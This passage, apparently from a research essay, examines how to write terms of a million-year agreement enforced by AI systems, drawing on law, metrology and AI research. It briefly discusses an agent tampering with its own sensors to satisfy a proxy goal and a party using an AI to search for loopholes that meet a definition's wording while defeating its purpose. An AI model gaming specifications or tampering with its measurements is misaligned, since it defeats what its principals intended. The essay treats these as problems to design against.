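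The amount of surveillance depends more on a term's subject than on its form. Whether the ban on torture is a list of acts or a statement of purpose, the enforcer has to look inside minds. Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial facility to prevent galactic disasters. Earl and Andy's ban would protect even a single mind, which might run on a machine too small for anyone else to care about. The essay allows for different levels of checking, with some tolerance for tax evasion and none for attempts to destroy the universe. An occasional error in the energy accounts is like tax evasion, but torture calls for much stricter checking, which would make the ban on it the most intrusive term in the bargain.

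### A thousand enforcers who cannot consult

Andy's copies and machines might be spread over many star systems, each with its own enforcer. Messages take tens of thousands of years to cross a large galaxy, so the enforcers would usually have to answer a new question without consulting each other.

Suppose there are 1,000 enforcers, and each reads a certain term in the common way with probability 0.99. If their readings are independent, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.00004. If the probability is 0.99999 each, the chance that they all agree is about 0.99 for a single question, but it falls to about 0.37 for agreement on every one of 100 separate questions.

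How much this matters depends on the term. At 0.99, about 10 of the 1,000 enforcers would depart from the common reading. If they miscounted Andy's energy, Earl would lose a little. If they permitted torture, the people in 10 star systems might suffer terribly while the other 990 stayed safe. A ban on destroying the universe would fail if even one enforcer misread it.

The majority votes that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes can help within each system. If there are only two possible readings and five independent judges are each right 99 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong on about one in 100,000 questions. With five such judges in each of the 1,000 systems, the chance that every system reaches the common reading is again about 0.99.

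Enforcers are independent if one making a mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make the same mistake. Identical enforcers are not independent, because 1,000 copies of one program, given the same question and evidence, would normally all give the same answer. If the program has a 1 percent chance of error, there is a 99 percent chance that all the copies are right and a 1 percent chance that all are wrong. The expected number of mistaken enforcers is still 10, the same as for independent enforcers. A vote among five identical judges would likewise be no more accurate than one judge's decision.

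A numerical example illustrates the trade-off that Forethought describes. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every enforcer has the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all are flawed. With 10 independent designs, each used in a tenth of the star systems, the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to about 9.6 percent, but there is practically no chance that all 10 are. Earl might prefer 10 designs for making copies of himself, because he would almost certainly get most of what he wanted. A single well-tested design looks better where one failure anywhere would be fatal.

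Enforcers who start out identical may diverge as they meet different cases and learn different things. A fixed definition leaves less room than an intent clause for those differences to affect their decisions. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, raises a similar difficulty about words such as "reasonable". Such words can guide people in a way that respects their intelligence, but it may be hard to align how people apply them to themselves with how officials later apply them.

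### Coordination and literal wording

Experiments suggest that people read rules differently when they need to agree. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, ran studies with a total of 5,794 participants in 15 countries. One rule they used, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), punished any driver whose breath test showed a trace of alcohol. The rule's purpose was to prevent accidents, but its text applied to a driver who had only used mouthwash containing alcohol and not to a dangerous driver who had taken ecstasy.

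Participants considered both a rule's text and its purpose, but they generally relied more on the text, and legal experts did so more strongly than laypeople. In a further experiment, giving pairs of participants an incentive to choose the same answer without communicating made them favour the literal meaning even more. Hannikainen and colleagues explain that the text serves as a focal point, an option people can settle on because each expects the other to do the same. People can see the same words even when they disagree about what a rule is for or how much its purpose matters.

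The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which participants judged whether people had broken a rule against vehicles in a park. They more often found a violation when someone mounted a truck on a pedestal as a monument, which violates only the rule's text, than when someone walked through the park swinging a chainsaw, which violates only its purpose.

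Enforcers who read the alcohol rule literally would agree with each other about Earl and Andy, but they would decide both cases wrongly given the rule's purpose. If designers reward enforcers for matching one another, the enforcers could end up applying even an intent clause literally, based on whatever concrete words it contains. Designers who want enforcers to follow the parties' aims would have to accept some disagreement or find something other than the text for enforcers to agree on.

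Past decisions might help enforcers agree on how to read a term. Salima Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Christophe Heintz report two follow-up experiments in the University of Tartu's *Law's Many Users* (2025), a collection of conference abstracts. In the first, with 176 participants, people who had already coordinated successfully with a partner tended to keep reading the rule as that partner did, whether by its text or by its purpose. In the second, 175 participants were given a new rule, and they carried over the habit of reading literally but not the habit of following the purpose. If enforcers behaved the same way, shared rulings on what counts as a copy of Earl would do little to help them agree about the purpose of the ban on torture, and they would need rulings on that term too.

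These were short experiments in which people judged simple rules, and AI enforcers might not respond as people do. But in the tests of language models described earlier, a shared method of interpretation also usually reduced disagreement.

A focal point has little effect on someone who has no reason to coordinate. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* describes an experiment on a property dispute in which a legal rule affected compliance only when the parties had some need to coordinate. Clear wording might help 1,000 enforcers agree with each other, but it would not by itself give Andy a reason to obey them.

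### Who holds the power to decide

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), defends rules as a way to allocate power, a reason largely separate from cost or accuracy. A rule limits which facts an official may act on, even when other facts would lead to a better decision, and so leaves part of the decision with whoever wrote the rule. A drafter may want this because the officials are incompetent or corrupt, or because the drafter thinks someone else should decide even when the officials are capable.

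The argument is unusually strong here because a nightwatchman would be more powerful than everyone around it. If it misread an open-ended term, Andy could neither resist nor appeal, and Earl would not hear of it in time. A broad instruction to prevent suffering could justify interfering in almost anything in Andromeda. Even if the men trusted the nightwatchman's judgment, they might want a narrow ban to keep it out of matters they never agreed to give it.

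A term can be fully checkable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the agreement requires Andy to send a tenth of his energy to machines running programs that match the scan of Earl. Andy could run the same hour of dreamless sleep over and over. The meters would show the right amount of energy and every program would match the scan, but Earl would get almost nothing he wanted.

In that case, the rule shifts power from the enforcer to Andy, who decides everything it leaves out. Earl therefore has to weigh the risk that the enforcer makes a mistake against the risk that Andy acts in his own interest. For the copies, Andy has a direct reason to do as little as he can, which favours giving the enforcer some discretion. Granting it a general power over suffering is more dangerous, because an enforcer that misused that power could do far more damage than Andy could by doing less than he agreed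 to.

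## Writing a term as a fixed definition

If Earl and Andy decide to settle a term at signing, they still have to choose what to tie it to. They have five main options:

- They can name an object, such as the scan of Earl's mind, and treat whatever matches it as a copy of Earl.
- They can state a quantity, such as a fixed number of joules a year.
- They can use an index, a figure that somebody will measure later, such as the price of energy in Andromeda.
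- They can use a constant of nature, such as the frequency that atomic clocks count.
- They can specify a test procedure and accept its result. A mind might count as suffering, for example, if a certain program gives its records a score above 50.

People have used all five options in laws and contracts, and some of those have stayed in force long enough to show how the options last or fail.

### Rents in money and in corn

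*The Hampshire Lands of Corpus Christi College, Oxford, and Their Management 1500-1650* (Waight, 1995) describes a college that lived on rents from farmland. Landlords and tenants in the early sixteenth century commonly treated these rents as fixed. When prices rose sharply later in the century, the college had to spend more to feed, clothe and pay its members, and it fell into financial difficulty along with others. In 1576 Parliament tried to help by requiring the colleges' tenants to pay part of their rent in corn (grain).

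*Prices and Wages in England* explains how the Act worked in Winchester. Tenants owed a third of each rent in wheat, at 6 shillings and 8 pence a quarter (a measure of eight bushels), or in malt, at 5 shillings a quarter. A tenant who owed £1 in wheat therefore owed three quarters every year, whatever wheat cost. A tenant who did not deliver the grain had to pay what it had sold for in Winchester on the last market day before the rent fell due.

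Two centuries later, Adam Smith compared the two kinds of rent in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Citing the jurist William Blackstone, he reported that the corn third commonly brought in nearly double what the other two-thirds did. If a lease of 1576 charged £3, the £2 due in money was still £2, while the £1 due in corn had grown to nearly £4. Smith concluded that the money rents had fallen to little more than a quarter of their old value in corn. The coins still contained almost the same amount of silver, so he attributed the whole loss to a fall in the value of silver. His estimate may overstate the fall, because the corn was worth more than a third of the rent from the start if the Act set its rates below the market price of 1576.

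Even so, a fixed sum of money is a poor choice for a long agreement. If it lost three-quarters of its value every 200 years, less than a millionth of that value would remain after 2,000 years.

Smith thought labour was the true measure of value, but people had seldom recorded wages at distant times and places. He therefore used corn for comparisons across centuries, because its prices were better known, though it was a slightly less accurate measure. Corn fed the labourers, so a given amount of it would buy roughly the same amount of work from one century to the next. Over short periods he preferred silver, because the price of corn could double in a year while silver often held its value for 50 years or more. A drafter who tests an index over a decade may therefore choose one that works badly over a century.

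A fixed quantity can also become unfair between parties. In *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, a later part of the same work, Smith discusses Britain's land tax, which charged each district according to a valuation that never changed. He argued that even if such a tax is equal at first, it becomes unequal as some districts improve their land more than others. Earl and Andy avoid this problem by promising a tenth of their energy instead of a fixed amount.

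### A price index that stopped tracking costs

In 1967 the aluminium producer Alcoa agreed to smelt metal for the wire maker Essex until 1983, under a contract that Essex could extend to 1988. *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* (Teitelbaum, 1980), the judgment in the dispute that followed, describes unusually careful drafting. Alcoa hired the economist Alan Greenspan to help design the price formula. The price started at 15 cents a pound, of which 3 cents represented Alcoa's non-labour costs and would rise or fall with the government's Wholesale Price Index for industrial goods. Both companies checked the history of the index, which had stayed within 5 percent of the relevant costs for 20 years. Alcoa aimed for a profit of about 4 cents a pound, and both sides could expect that profit to stay between 1 and 7 cents.

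Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity. From 1973, higher oil prices and the cost of pollution controls made electricity much more expensive, and Alcoa's costs rose far faster than industrial prices in general. In the figures below, the index and Alcoa's costs are both set to 100 in 1967.

| Year | Price index | Alcoa's non-labour costs | Costs above index by | Alcoa's profit per pound |
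|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102.5 | 110.5 | 8% | 5.8 cents |
| 1970 | 110.0 | 111.1 | 1% | 6.5 cents |
| 1971 | 114.1 | 131.8 | 16% | 5.4 cents |
| 1974 | 153.8 | 227.1 | 48% | 2.1 cents |
| 1975 | 171.5 | 289.4 | 69% | 0.2 cents |
| 1978 | 209.4 | 574.2 | 174% | loss of 10.5 cents |

By 1978 the part of the price tied to the index had risen from 3 cents a pound to about 6.3 cents, while the costs the index was meant to track had risen from about 4 cents to 22.7 cents. Essex was reselling some of the metal for about 73 cents a pound, roughly twice what it had paid. Judge Teitelbaum estimated that Alcoa would lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract.

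The index still measured the general level of industrial prices, which had been a good guide to one smelter's costs only while electricity and other industrial goods rose in price together. The labour part of the formula avoided this problem because it followed the wages Alcoa paid at the plant. But a formula that passes on everything a seller spends gives the seller less reason to spend carefully, and Essex had wanted an objective measure.

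Essex argued that Alcoa had accepted the risk. The contract capped the price at 65 percent of a published market price but set no floor, and Alcoa could have asked for one. Judge Teitelbaum answered that the companies had left out a floor because they thought such a loss too remote to be worth more drafting. In his view, they had knowingly taken a limited risk, and nothing in the contract showed that Alcoa had accepted an unlimited one. He therefore changed the price. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, and its critics think that companies this sophisticated should be held to the formulas they sign.

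Alcoa escaped its pricing formula only because a court looked past the wording to the formula's purpose. Unless Earl and Andy give their enforcers that power, a failed index would go on setting the price. They could also make failure less likely by tying each term to the thing it concerns instead of to a broad average that has happened to move with it. A term tied to an index also depends on the index's publisher. The US government renamed the Wholesale Price Index the Producer Price Index in 1978, and statistical agencies sometimes stop publishing an index altogether.

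### A legal rule for a million years

A U.S. regulation covers the same length of time as Earl and Andy's bargain. The government planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit how much radiation could reach the public. In 2001 the EPA set a limit of 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. By a widely cited estimate, the average American receives 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

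Nevada and several other parties sued, and in 2004 a federal court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff. Congress had required EPA to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had seen no scientific basis for that cutoff and thought it feasible to assess the site for about a million years. According to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), the agency kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and proposed 350 millirem for the rest of the million, but adopted 100 after objections. EPA argued that projections over hundreds of thousands of years become so uncertain that testing them against a very small dose makes little sense, and that international bodies already recommended 100 millirem as a limit for the public.

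EPA made such a limit workable by fixing most of the assumptions about the future. The text in force, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), requires the Department of Energy, which would run the site, to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for a licence in June 2008. The department calculates the dose to an imaginary person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two litres of it a day, and eats and lives like the present residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley.

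The calculations may vary geology, groundwater and climate, although they can use constant conditions to represent the climate after the first 10,000 years. EPA wanted to avoid "unresolvable speculation" about the timing of future climates. The regulation also sets its own duration by definition. It describes the period of geological stability as the time during which scientists can project the site's behaviour within a reasonable range. Applying that description would require judgement, but the regulation then adds a fixed end: "This period is defined to end at 1 million years after disposal."

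These stipulations let a regulator reach a decision. Without them, the department could argue that doctors will have cured cancer by the year 5000, and its opponents could argue that people will have forgotten the waste and built a city over it. Nobody could prove either claim. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* notes that the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead.

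Under a fixed definition, the calculation may have little to do with anyone who lives near the site. The repository could pass and still harm people who are more sensitive to radiation than we are, or fail because of doses that nobody would ever receive. EPA and the Academy both warned against reading the projections as predictions.

The regulation also allows the department to ignore any natural event with a chance of less than one in 100 million a year. An event just below that threshold has about a 1 percent chance of happening within a million years. With 50 separate events of that kind, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39 percent. Earl and Andy could use a similar cutoff to keep a definition short, but they should first add up the chances of everything it excludes.

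Fixing assumptions about the future works better for Yucca Mountain than it would for Earl and Andy. The regulator compares the projections with the limits before granting a licence, so the assumptions mainly have to support a decision made near the start. Nobody has to measure a real person's dose in year 700,000. Earl, however, cares about what Andy does then. If their agreement required the enforcer to assume that technology never changes, they would be deliberately leaving out the energy from black holes.

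EPA also allowed for some changes. It can amend the regulation after inviting public comment. The regulator may also let the department use newer scientific factors for converting exposure into a dose, if recognised scientific bodies have issued them and EPA has adopted them. EPA itself updated these factors in the 2008 version, as scientists' models of the body improved.

### The metre and the kilogram

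Scientists have redefined the metre several times while keeping its length almost the same. In the 1790s, French scientists defined it as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator and made a platinum bar of that length. Later surveys showed that the bar was about a fifth of a millimetre too short. By then, people had based their measurements on the bar, so the scientists in charge kept it and gave up the original definition. A new bar replaced it in 1889. In 1960, an international conference redefined the metre as a fixed number of wavelengths of light from krypton atoms, and since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

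The changes to the definition were meant to keep the metre's length the same. The conference chose the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second because it matched the old metre as closely as anyone could measure. Using 1/300,000,000 instead would have made every existing ruler and map wrong by about 0.07 percent.

The kilogram depended on a single object for much longer. From 1889 it was the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. About a century later, scientists compared the cylinder with its official copies and found that their masses had diverged by around 50 millionths of a gram. Nobody could say for certain which had changed, but by definition the cylinder's mass was still exactly one kilogram. Since 2019 the definition has instead used the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, again with a value that left the unit's size practically unchanged.

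Neither modern definition specifies how to measure anything. A laboratory can measure a kilogram with an electromagnetic balance, by counting the atoms in a sphere of silicon, or by a method nobody has invented yet. This suits Earl and Andy because Andy would not have to carry a metal cylinder for 2.5 million light-years or keep it clean, and his instruments could improve without any change to the agreement.

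But although constants of nature can define the joule exactly, they cannot settle which joules Earl and Andy mean by "usable". The history of the metre is also less encouraging than it first looks, because each improvement needed an organisation with the authority to replace the old wording and a shared understanding of what the unit was for. If the French scientists had signed a million-year agreement in 1799 and then lost contact with each other, their successors would still be using the platinum bar.

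### A million years in days and in seconds

The duration of the bargain looks like the easiest term to define, and a constant of nature solves most of the problem. Suppose the two men write "365,250,000 days", which is a million years of 365.25 days each. The Earth's rotation is slowing, which lengthens the day by about 1.7 milliseconds a century. After a million years the day would be 17 seconds longer than it is now, so the average day over the whole period would be about 8.5 seconds longer than today's.

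365,250,000 days × 8.5 seconds ≈ 3.1 billion seconds ≈ 98 years

If they instead count each day as 86,400 seconds on an atomic clock, the bargain ends about 98 years earlier, though this figure is rough because the rate of slowing varies. A century is only 0.01 percent of the term, but it is a long time for it to be unclear whether Andy may torture someone. Writing the term as "3.15576 × 10¹³ seconds" removes the doubt with almost no extra effort.

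The starting date is harder to define. Andromeda and the Sun are approaching each other at about 300 kilometres a second, a thousandth of the speed of light. According to relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Over 2.5 million light-years, they would disagree by about 2,500 years, so a clause requiring both men to begin "at the same moment" would be imprecise. They could avoid the problem by having each man's obligation start at a local event, such as his enforcer switching on, and run for a set number of seconds on a clock beside the machines he has promised to run.

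### When later science has no place for a concept

Even a definition with exact units depends on concepts that science may abandon. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem in artificial agents. Programmers may define an agent's goal in terms of its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the agent has to work out what its goal now refers to.

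De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Suppose that both the old and the new model consist of a limited number of states. Each model gives the chance of moving from one state to another after each action, and the chance of each observation in each state. The method looks for a map, φ, that assigns every new state to one or more old states with certain probabilities, and a second map, ψ, that goes the other way. If the maps are good, the agent can predict what happens in the new model by translating its state into the old one, making the prediction there and translating back. The same should work in reverse. In symbols, the agent chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible:

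Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

- *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ are the chances of moving between states after action *x* in the old and new models.
- *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the chances of each observation.
- *D* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match.

The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

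De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

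A different goal would have translated less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would have given full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half value to the third. A definition of a copy of Earl could have the same problem if later science found something in Andromeda that was half a copy by the old wording. The ends of the corridor were easy to translate because the agent could see them. This suggests, though one small example cannot prove it, that definitions survive better when they rest on differences that people can observe directly.

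De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain kind of model and would take too much computing for large ones. A contract faces a more basic difficulty, because the method matches states that behave alike without regard to why anyone valued them. Two machines might behave identically while only one was conscious. If Earl cared about consciousness, the translation could preserve all the predictions and still leave out what Earl had bargained for.

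A drafter could try to avoid the problem by defining a term through a test. The Yucca Mountain regulation, for example, defines the solids dissolved in water as whatever a specified laboratory method finds. Enforcers can run such a test even if they no longer believe the theory behind it. De Blanc considers and rejects a similar solution for agents, in which the goal refers only to what the agent's sensors report. A sensor reading is only a proxy for the outside world, and an agent whose goal is a good reading may interfere with the sensor.

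### When a party searches for gaps

The definitions considered so far failed by accident, but people also look for ways to satisfy a definition while avoiding what it was meant to require. Smith observed that kings and governments had often reduced the metal in their coins, so that a debt of a given number of pounds could be repaid with less silver. He also described how bankers who faced a rush of withdrawals sometimes gained time by paying in sixpences, which slowed the payments but still gave customers the full amount they were legally owed.

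Andy would have far longer to look. Suppose that only one plan in a billion meets the wording of the agreement while defeating its purpose. If he tries 1,000 plans a year, he has about a 63 percent chance of finding one within a million years. An AI system that tests a million plans a second would try the same number in about 17 minutes. Fixed wording makes the search easier, because he can check privately whether a plan meets it and know that the enforcer will have to accept any plan that does.

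For example, the agreement might require Andy to run copies of Earl for a million years without saying where to put the clock. Time passes more slowly close to a black hole, so Andy could in principle run the copies there and keep the official clock far away. The copies would then live through only 1,000 years while the clock counted a million. To prevent this, the agreement should require the clock to be kept beside the machines.

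A definition can also encourage the change that makes it obsolete. If Andy owes a tenth of the energy he gets from starlight and fusion, he keeps 90 percent of that energy but all of the energy he gets from black holes. He therefore gains by switching to black holes even if each joule from them takes up to 11 percent more resources to produce. The earlier estimate of the break rate assumed that such changes happen by chance, but here the wording makes them more likely. So if a definition has worked well among people who had no reason to evade it, that is weak evidence that it will work with Andy.

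Earl can have AI systems look for gaps before he signs, but they would miss any that depend on later discoveries. He would do better to choose a measure that is hard to satisfy without doing what it is meant to measure. A rule that counted all the heat leaving Andy's machines, whatever its source, would give Andy no reason to prefer black holes, but it would not stop him from wasting his tenth. An anti-abuse clause could cover some of the remaining gaps, but the enforcer would then have to judge purposes again.

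### Signs that a definition is failing

Alcoa's figures showed signs of trouble several years before the losses began. The two companies knew that costs had stayed within 5 percent of the index for 20 years. If they had agreed to review the formula whenever the gap exceeded 5 percent, they would have held a needless review in 1968, when costs were 8 percent above the index but soon fell back. They would have held a second review in 1971, four years before Alcoa's profit fell below the 1 cent a pound that both had treated as the likely minimum. Earl and Andy should likewise record the range of results they expect, so that an enforcer can recognise a result that neither of them had in mind.

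Measuring the same thing in two ways also helps. The colleges could see what was happening to their money rents because the same tenants also paid in corn, and scientists found a problem with the kilogram by comparing the cylinder with its copies. An enforcer could record the waste heat from Andy's machines even if the agreement attached no consequence to it. If black holes supplied 99.9 percent of his energy, the machines would give off about 1,000 times as much heat as the energy covered by the definition could produce.

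Other signs are harder to measure. A party may start to act just outside the wording, as Andy would if every power station he built were of a kind the definition left out. One side may become unusually keen, as Essex was, to keep a term that the other would pay to escape. Trouble with the concepts may appear first in how people talk. If engineers in Andromeda use the word "program" only when they report to the enforcer, their science has probably replaced the concept, and somebody should work out a translation while some people still understand both the old idea and the new one.

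The enforcer has to look for these signs without waiting for a complaint, because Andy would have no reason to report a definition that had failed in his favour.

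## Writing a term as an intent clause

An enforcer that must apply a definition as written can do nothing if it sees the definition fail. An intent clause lets the enforcer respond by considering what Earl and Andy were trying to achieve. The two men then have to tell it what their aim was, where to look if it is unsure, and whose understanding to use once the world has changed.

### What to put in the clause

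A stated purpose can be narrow or broad. For the ban on torture, Earl and Andy could write any of these:

- Neither man permits anyone to cause a mind pain as bad as being burned.
- Neither man permits anyone to make a mind suffer severely.
- Both men want the universe to contain less suffering.

The narrowest version leaves out terror, despair and any misery that only future minds can feel. "Suffer severely" covers those, but the enforcer has to decide what counts as severe. The broadest version would let an enforcer permit torture in one place if it thought this would prevent more suffering elsewhere. A very abstract purpose can therefore authorise what the two men wanted to stop.

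The parties could also leave the purpose out and let the enforcer infer it, but this saves little effort if they already know the purpose. At signing, they could state in a dozen words whether Earl wants more people like him to exist or wants to go on living as himself, and nobody in Andromeda could work that out from the promise alone.

If the stated purpose doesn't decide a case, the enforcer will need other evidence. It could look at the rest of the agreement, the drafts and messages the parties exchanged, their private papers, or what they would probably have said if asked. Private papers may be the most candid, but Andy could write in his diary the night before signing that "a copy of Earl" includes a recording of Earl's voice. The parties can guard against this by allowing only records that both of them saw before they signed. It is hardest to establish what they would have said, but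 the enforcer may have no other evidence about things they never imagined.

### Past and present understandings of torture

Kaplow points out that an enforcer can apply a standard as people understood it when they adopted it or as people understand it at the time of the decision. Suppose that Earl and Andy ban making minds suffer severely, and that both believe simple control programs feel nothing. Their ban could apply in different ways to three later changes:

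| Later change | Everything as the parties understood it | Everything as people understand it later | The parties' aims with later facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists discover that a common control program feels severe pain | Running it is allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Andromedans come to think that agony inflicted for art is not torture | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Andromedans come to think that a century of enforced boredom is torture | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

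In the case of the control program, the men wanted to prevent suffering but were mistaken about where it occurs. An enforcer that preserved their mistake would defeat their aim. An enforcer that used later understandings would avoid this, but then a change in artistic taste could cancel part of the ban.

Keeping the parties' aims and updating only the facts works well in both of those cases, but the boredom case is harder. Perhaps enforced boredom really is torture and Earl and Andy failed to see it, as people in the past failed to see cruelties that seem obvious now. Earl cannot know in advance whether a change in attitudes will be an improvement. If he cares mainly about preventing suffering, he could ask for a clause that lets later understandings expand the ban but never narrow it. Andy would then accept duties whose burden neither man can estimate.

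Facts and attitudes are also hard to separate. Whether a program feels pain depends partly on what counts as feeling, so an enforcer whose attitudes had changed could sincerely describe the change as a discovery about programs.

### Commerce on the San Juan River

Courts face the same choice when they interpret old treaties. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, follows Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, the rules that treaty-following AI agents would also have to apply. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in context and in the light of its "object and purpose". Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related documents that the parties accepted when they made the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of three things from outside the text:

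- later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means
- later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning
- other relevant rules of international law that apply between them

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes all this as "a single combined operation". Under Article 32, an interpreter may use negotiating records to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

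Under these rules, purpose helps an interpreter read the words but does not replace them. An intent clause gives purpose more weight. Earl and Andy would also lack two of the usual aids to interpretation, because they cannot make a later agreement and neither will see how the other carries out the bargain until it is over.

The effect of a treaty can depend on whether its words keep the meaning they had when it was signed. An 1858 treaty between Nicaragua and Costa Rica gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio", a phrase about commerce. Costa Rican boats eventually began to carry tourists. Nicaragua argued that "comercio" had meant trade in goods in 1858 and should keep that meaning. Costa Rica argued that the word covered almost any dealings between people, including visits by public officials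 to riverside villages.

The International Court of Justice (2009) rejected both readings. It held that a court should presume, as a general rule, that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if they used a generic term, knowing that its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty is for a very long period or "of continuing duration". The Court found that "comercio" is generic because it refers to a class of activity, and that the treaty has no end date. It therefore used the present meaning, which covers carrying passengers, including tourists, if somebody pays more than a token price for the trip. That meaning does not cover police boats or free public services.

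According to the Court, this reading follows the parties' intention in 1858, because they intended the meaning to change. *Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2009) replied that neither country had produced evidence of such an intention. A Spanish dictionary of 1852 defined "comercio" mainly as buying, selling and exchanging things, and Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted rights over its own river that would expand as a word's meaning changed. Skotnikov still agreed that Costa Rica could carry tourists. Costa Rican operators had done so for at least ten years, and Nicaragua had regulated them without protesting, although it had repeatedly objected to police boats.

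Guillaume (2009), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, also doubted the Court's presumption but thought the original meaning probably included paying passengers. In the mid-nineteenth century, emigrants from the east coast of the United States used the river on their way to California, and boatmen already charged for carrying people. Since all three approaches gave the same answer, the case is a weak test of which one is best. They would have given different answers if the boats had carried something that nobody counted as commerce in 1858 and that Nicaragua had always objected to.

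Guillaume also lists earlier cases in which courts and arbitrators kept a term's original meaning or let it change. Four of the five examples of fixed meaning concern where a border runs, and involve terms such as the "mouth" of a river. The terms whose meanings changed were broader, such as the "well-being and development" of peoples. Guillaume observes that treaties seldom state which reading the parties want, so courts must rely on presumptions.

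Under the Court's test, the meaning of almost every important word in Earl and Andy's bargain would evolve, because words like "torture" and "energy" are generic and a million years is a very long period. The two men should therefore state which reading they want for each term. Otherwise, an enforcer that follows the Court will use later understandings, including the Andromedans' views on art. Skotnikov's reasoning could not help them, because Earl's failure to protest would show only that the news had not reached him.

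### Gifts that outlive their purpose

Charity law deals with purposes that outlive the people who chose them. *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, the report of an 1867 Massachusetts case, notes that charitable gifts are exempt from the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far into the future people can control property. A gift may therefore last longer than the problem it addresses. Courts can redirect such a gift to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy pres, old French for "as near as possible".

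In the Massachusetts case, *Jackson v. Phillips*, a man had left money to trustees for books, newspapers, speeches and other ways of turning public opinion against slavery. The United States had abolished slavery by the time the court decided the case, but Justice Gray did not let the gift fail. Chief Justice Chapman later recorded in *Attorney General v. Garrison* that the court's decree directed the money to an organisation that would spend it on the education, support and general interests of the freed people.

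The trustees then disagreed about how to do this. Two of the nine had declined to serve. *Attorney General v. Garrison* reports that four of the other seven wanted to give no more than $5,000 to the organisation's schools and use the rest for something else. The court unanimously held that the money must support the schools. These trustees had all been chosen to carry on a campaign against slavery, but that purpose did not settle what should come after it.

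The Buck Trust raised a different problem. Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left $7.6 million to help the needy in Marin and for other charitable purposes in the county, according to *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998). Most of it was stock in an oil company, and its value rose sharply when Shell bought the company in 1979. By the time of the court case, the trust held $420 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*. That was about 55 times the original gift.

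The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* explains that the foundation was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to Marin, the wealthiest county in the San Francisco Bay Area, far more than it gave all the other counties combined. The foundation asked a court to let it spend the money across the region. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust* describes the argument that Mrs Buck would not have limited her gift to Marin if she had known how much it would be worth.

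The foundation lost in 1986, and the money stayed in Marin under a new trustee. People there could still carry out the purpose Mrs Buck had chosen, so it did not matter that the money might do more good elsewhere. The Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* recounts that the parties agreed to settle after the trial entered its sixth month, so the decision carries less weight than an appeal court's would.

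These cases distinguish a purpose that has become impossible to carry out from one that is only inefficient. If scientists proved that no machine could ever run a copy of Earl, an enforcer following this approach could look for the nearest substitute. But the enforcer would have to refuse a change if Andy found that the energy for one copy could instead support a thousand happy strangers.

The strict line suits this term because Andy would be the one proposing alternatives. Over a million years, he could probably always find a use of the energy that suited him and seemed better by some measure. But the line can be harsh. Suppose the men expected a tenth of Andy's energy to run a million copies, and it turns out to be enough for only one. The purpose is still possible, so the term stays the same, although Earl might gladly have accepted a substitute. Earl and Andy could loosen the line for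 such cases, but they would have to say how great a shortfall counts as failure.

### Asking stored minds

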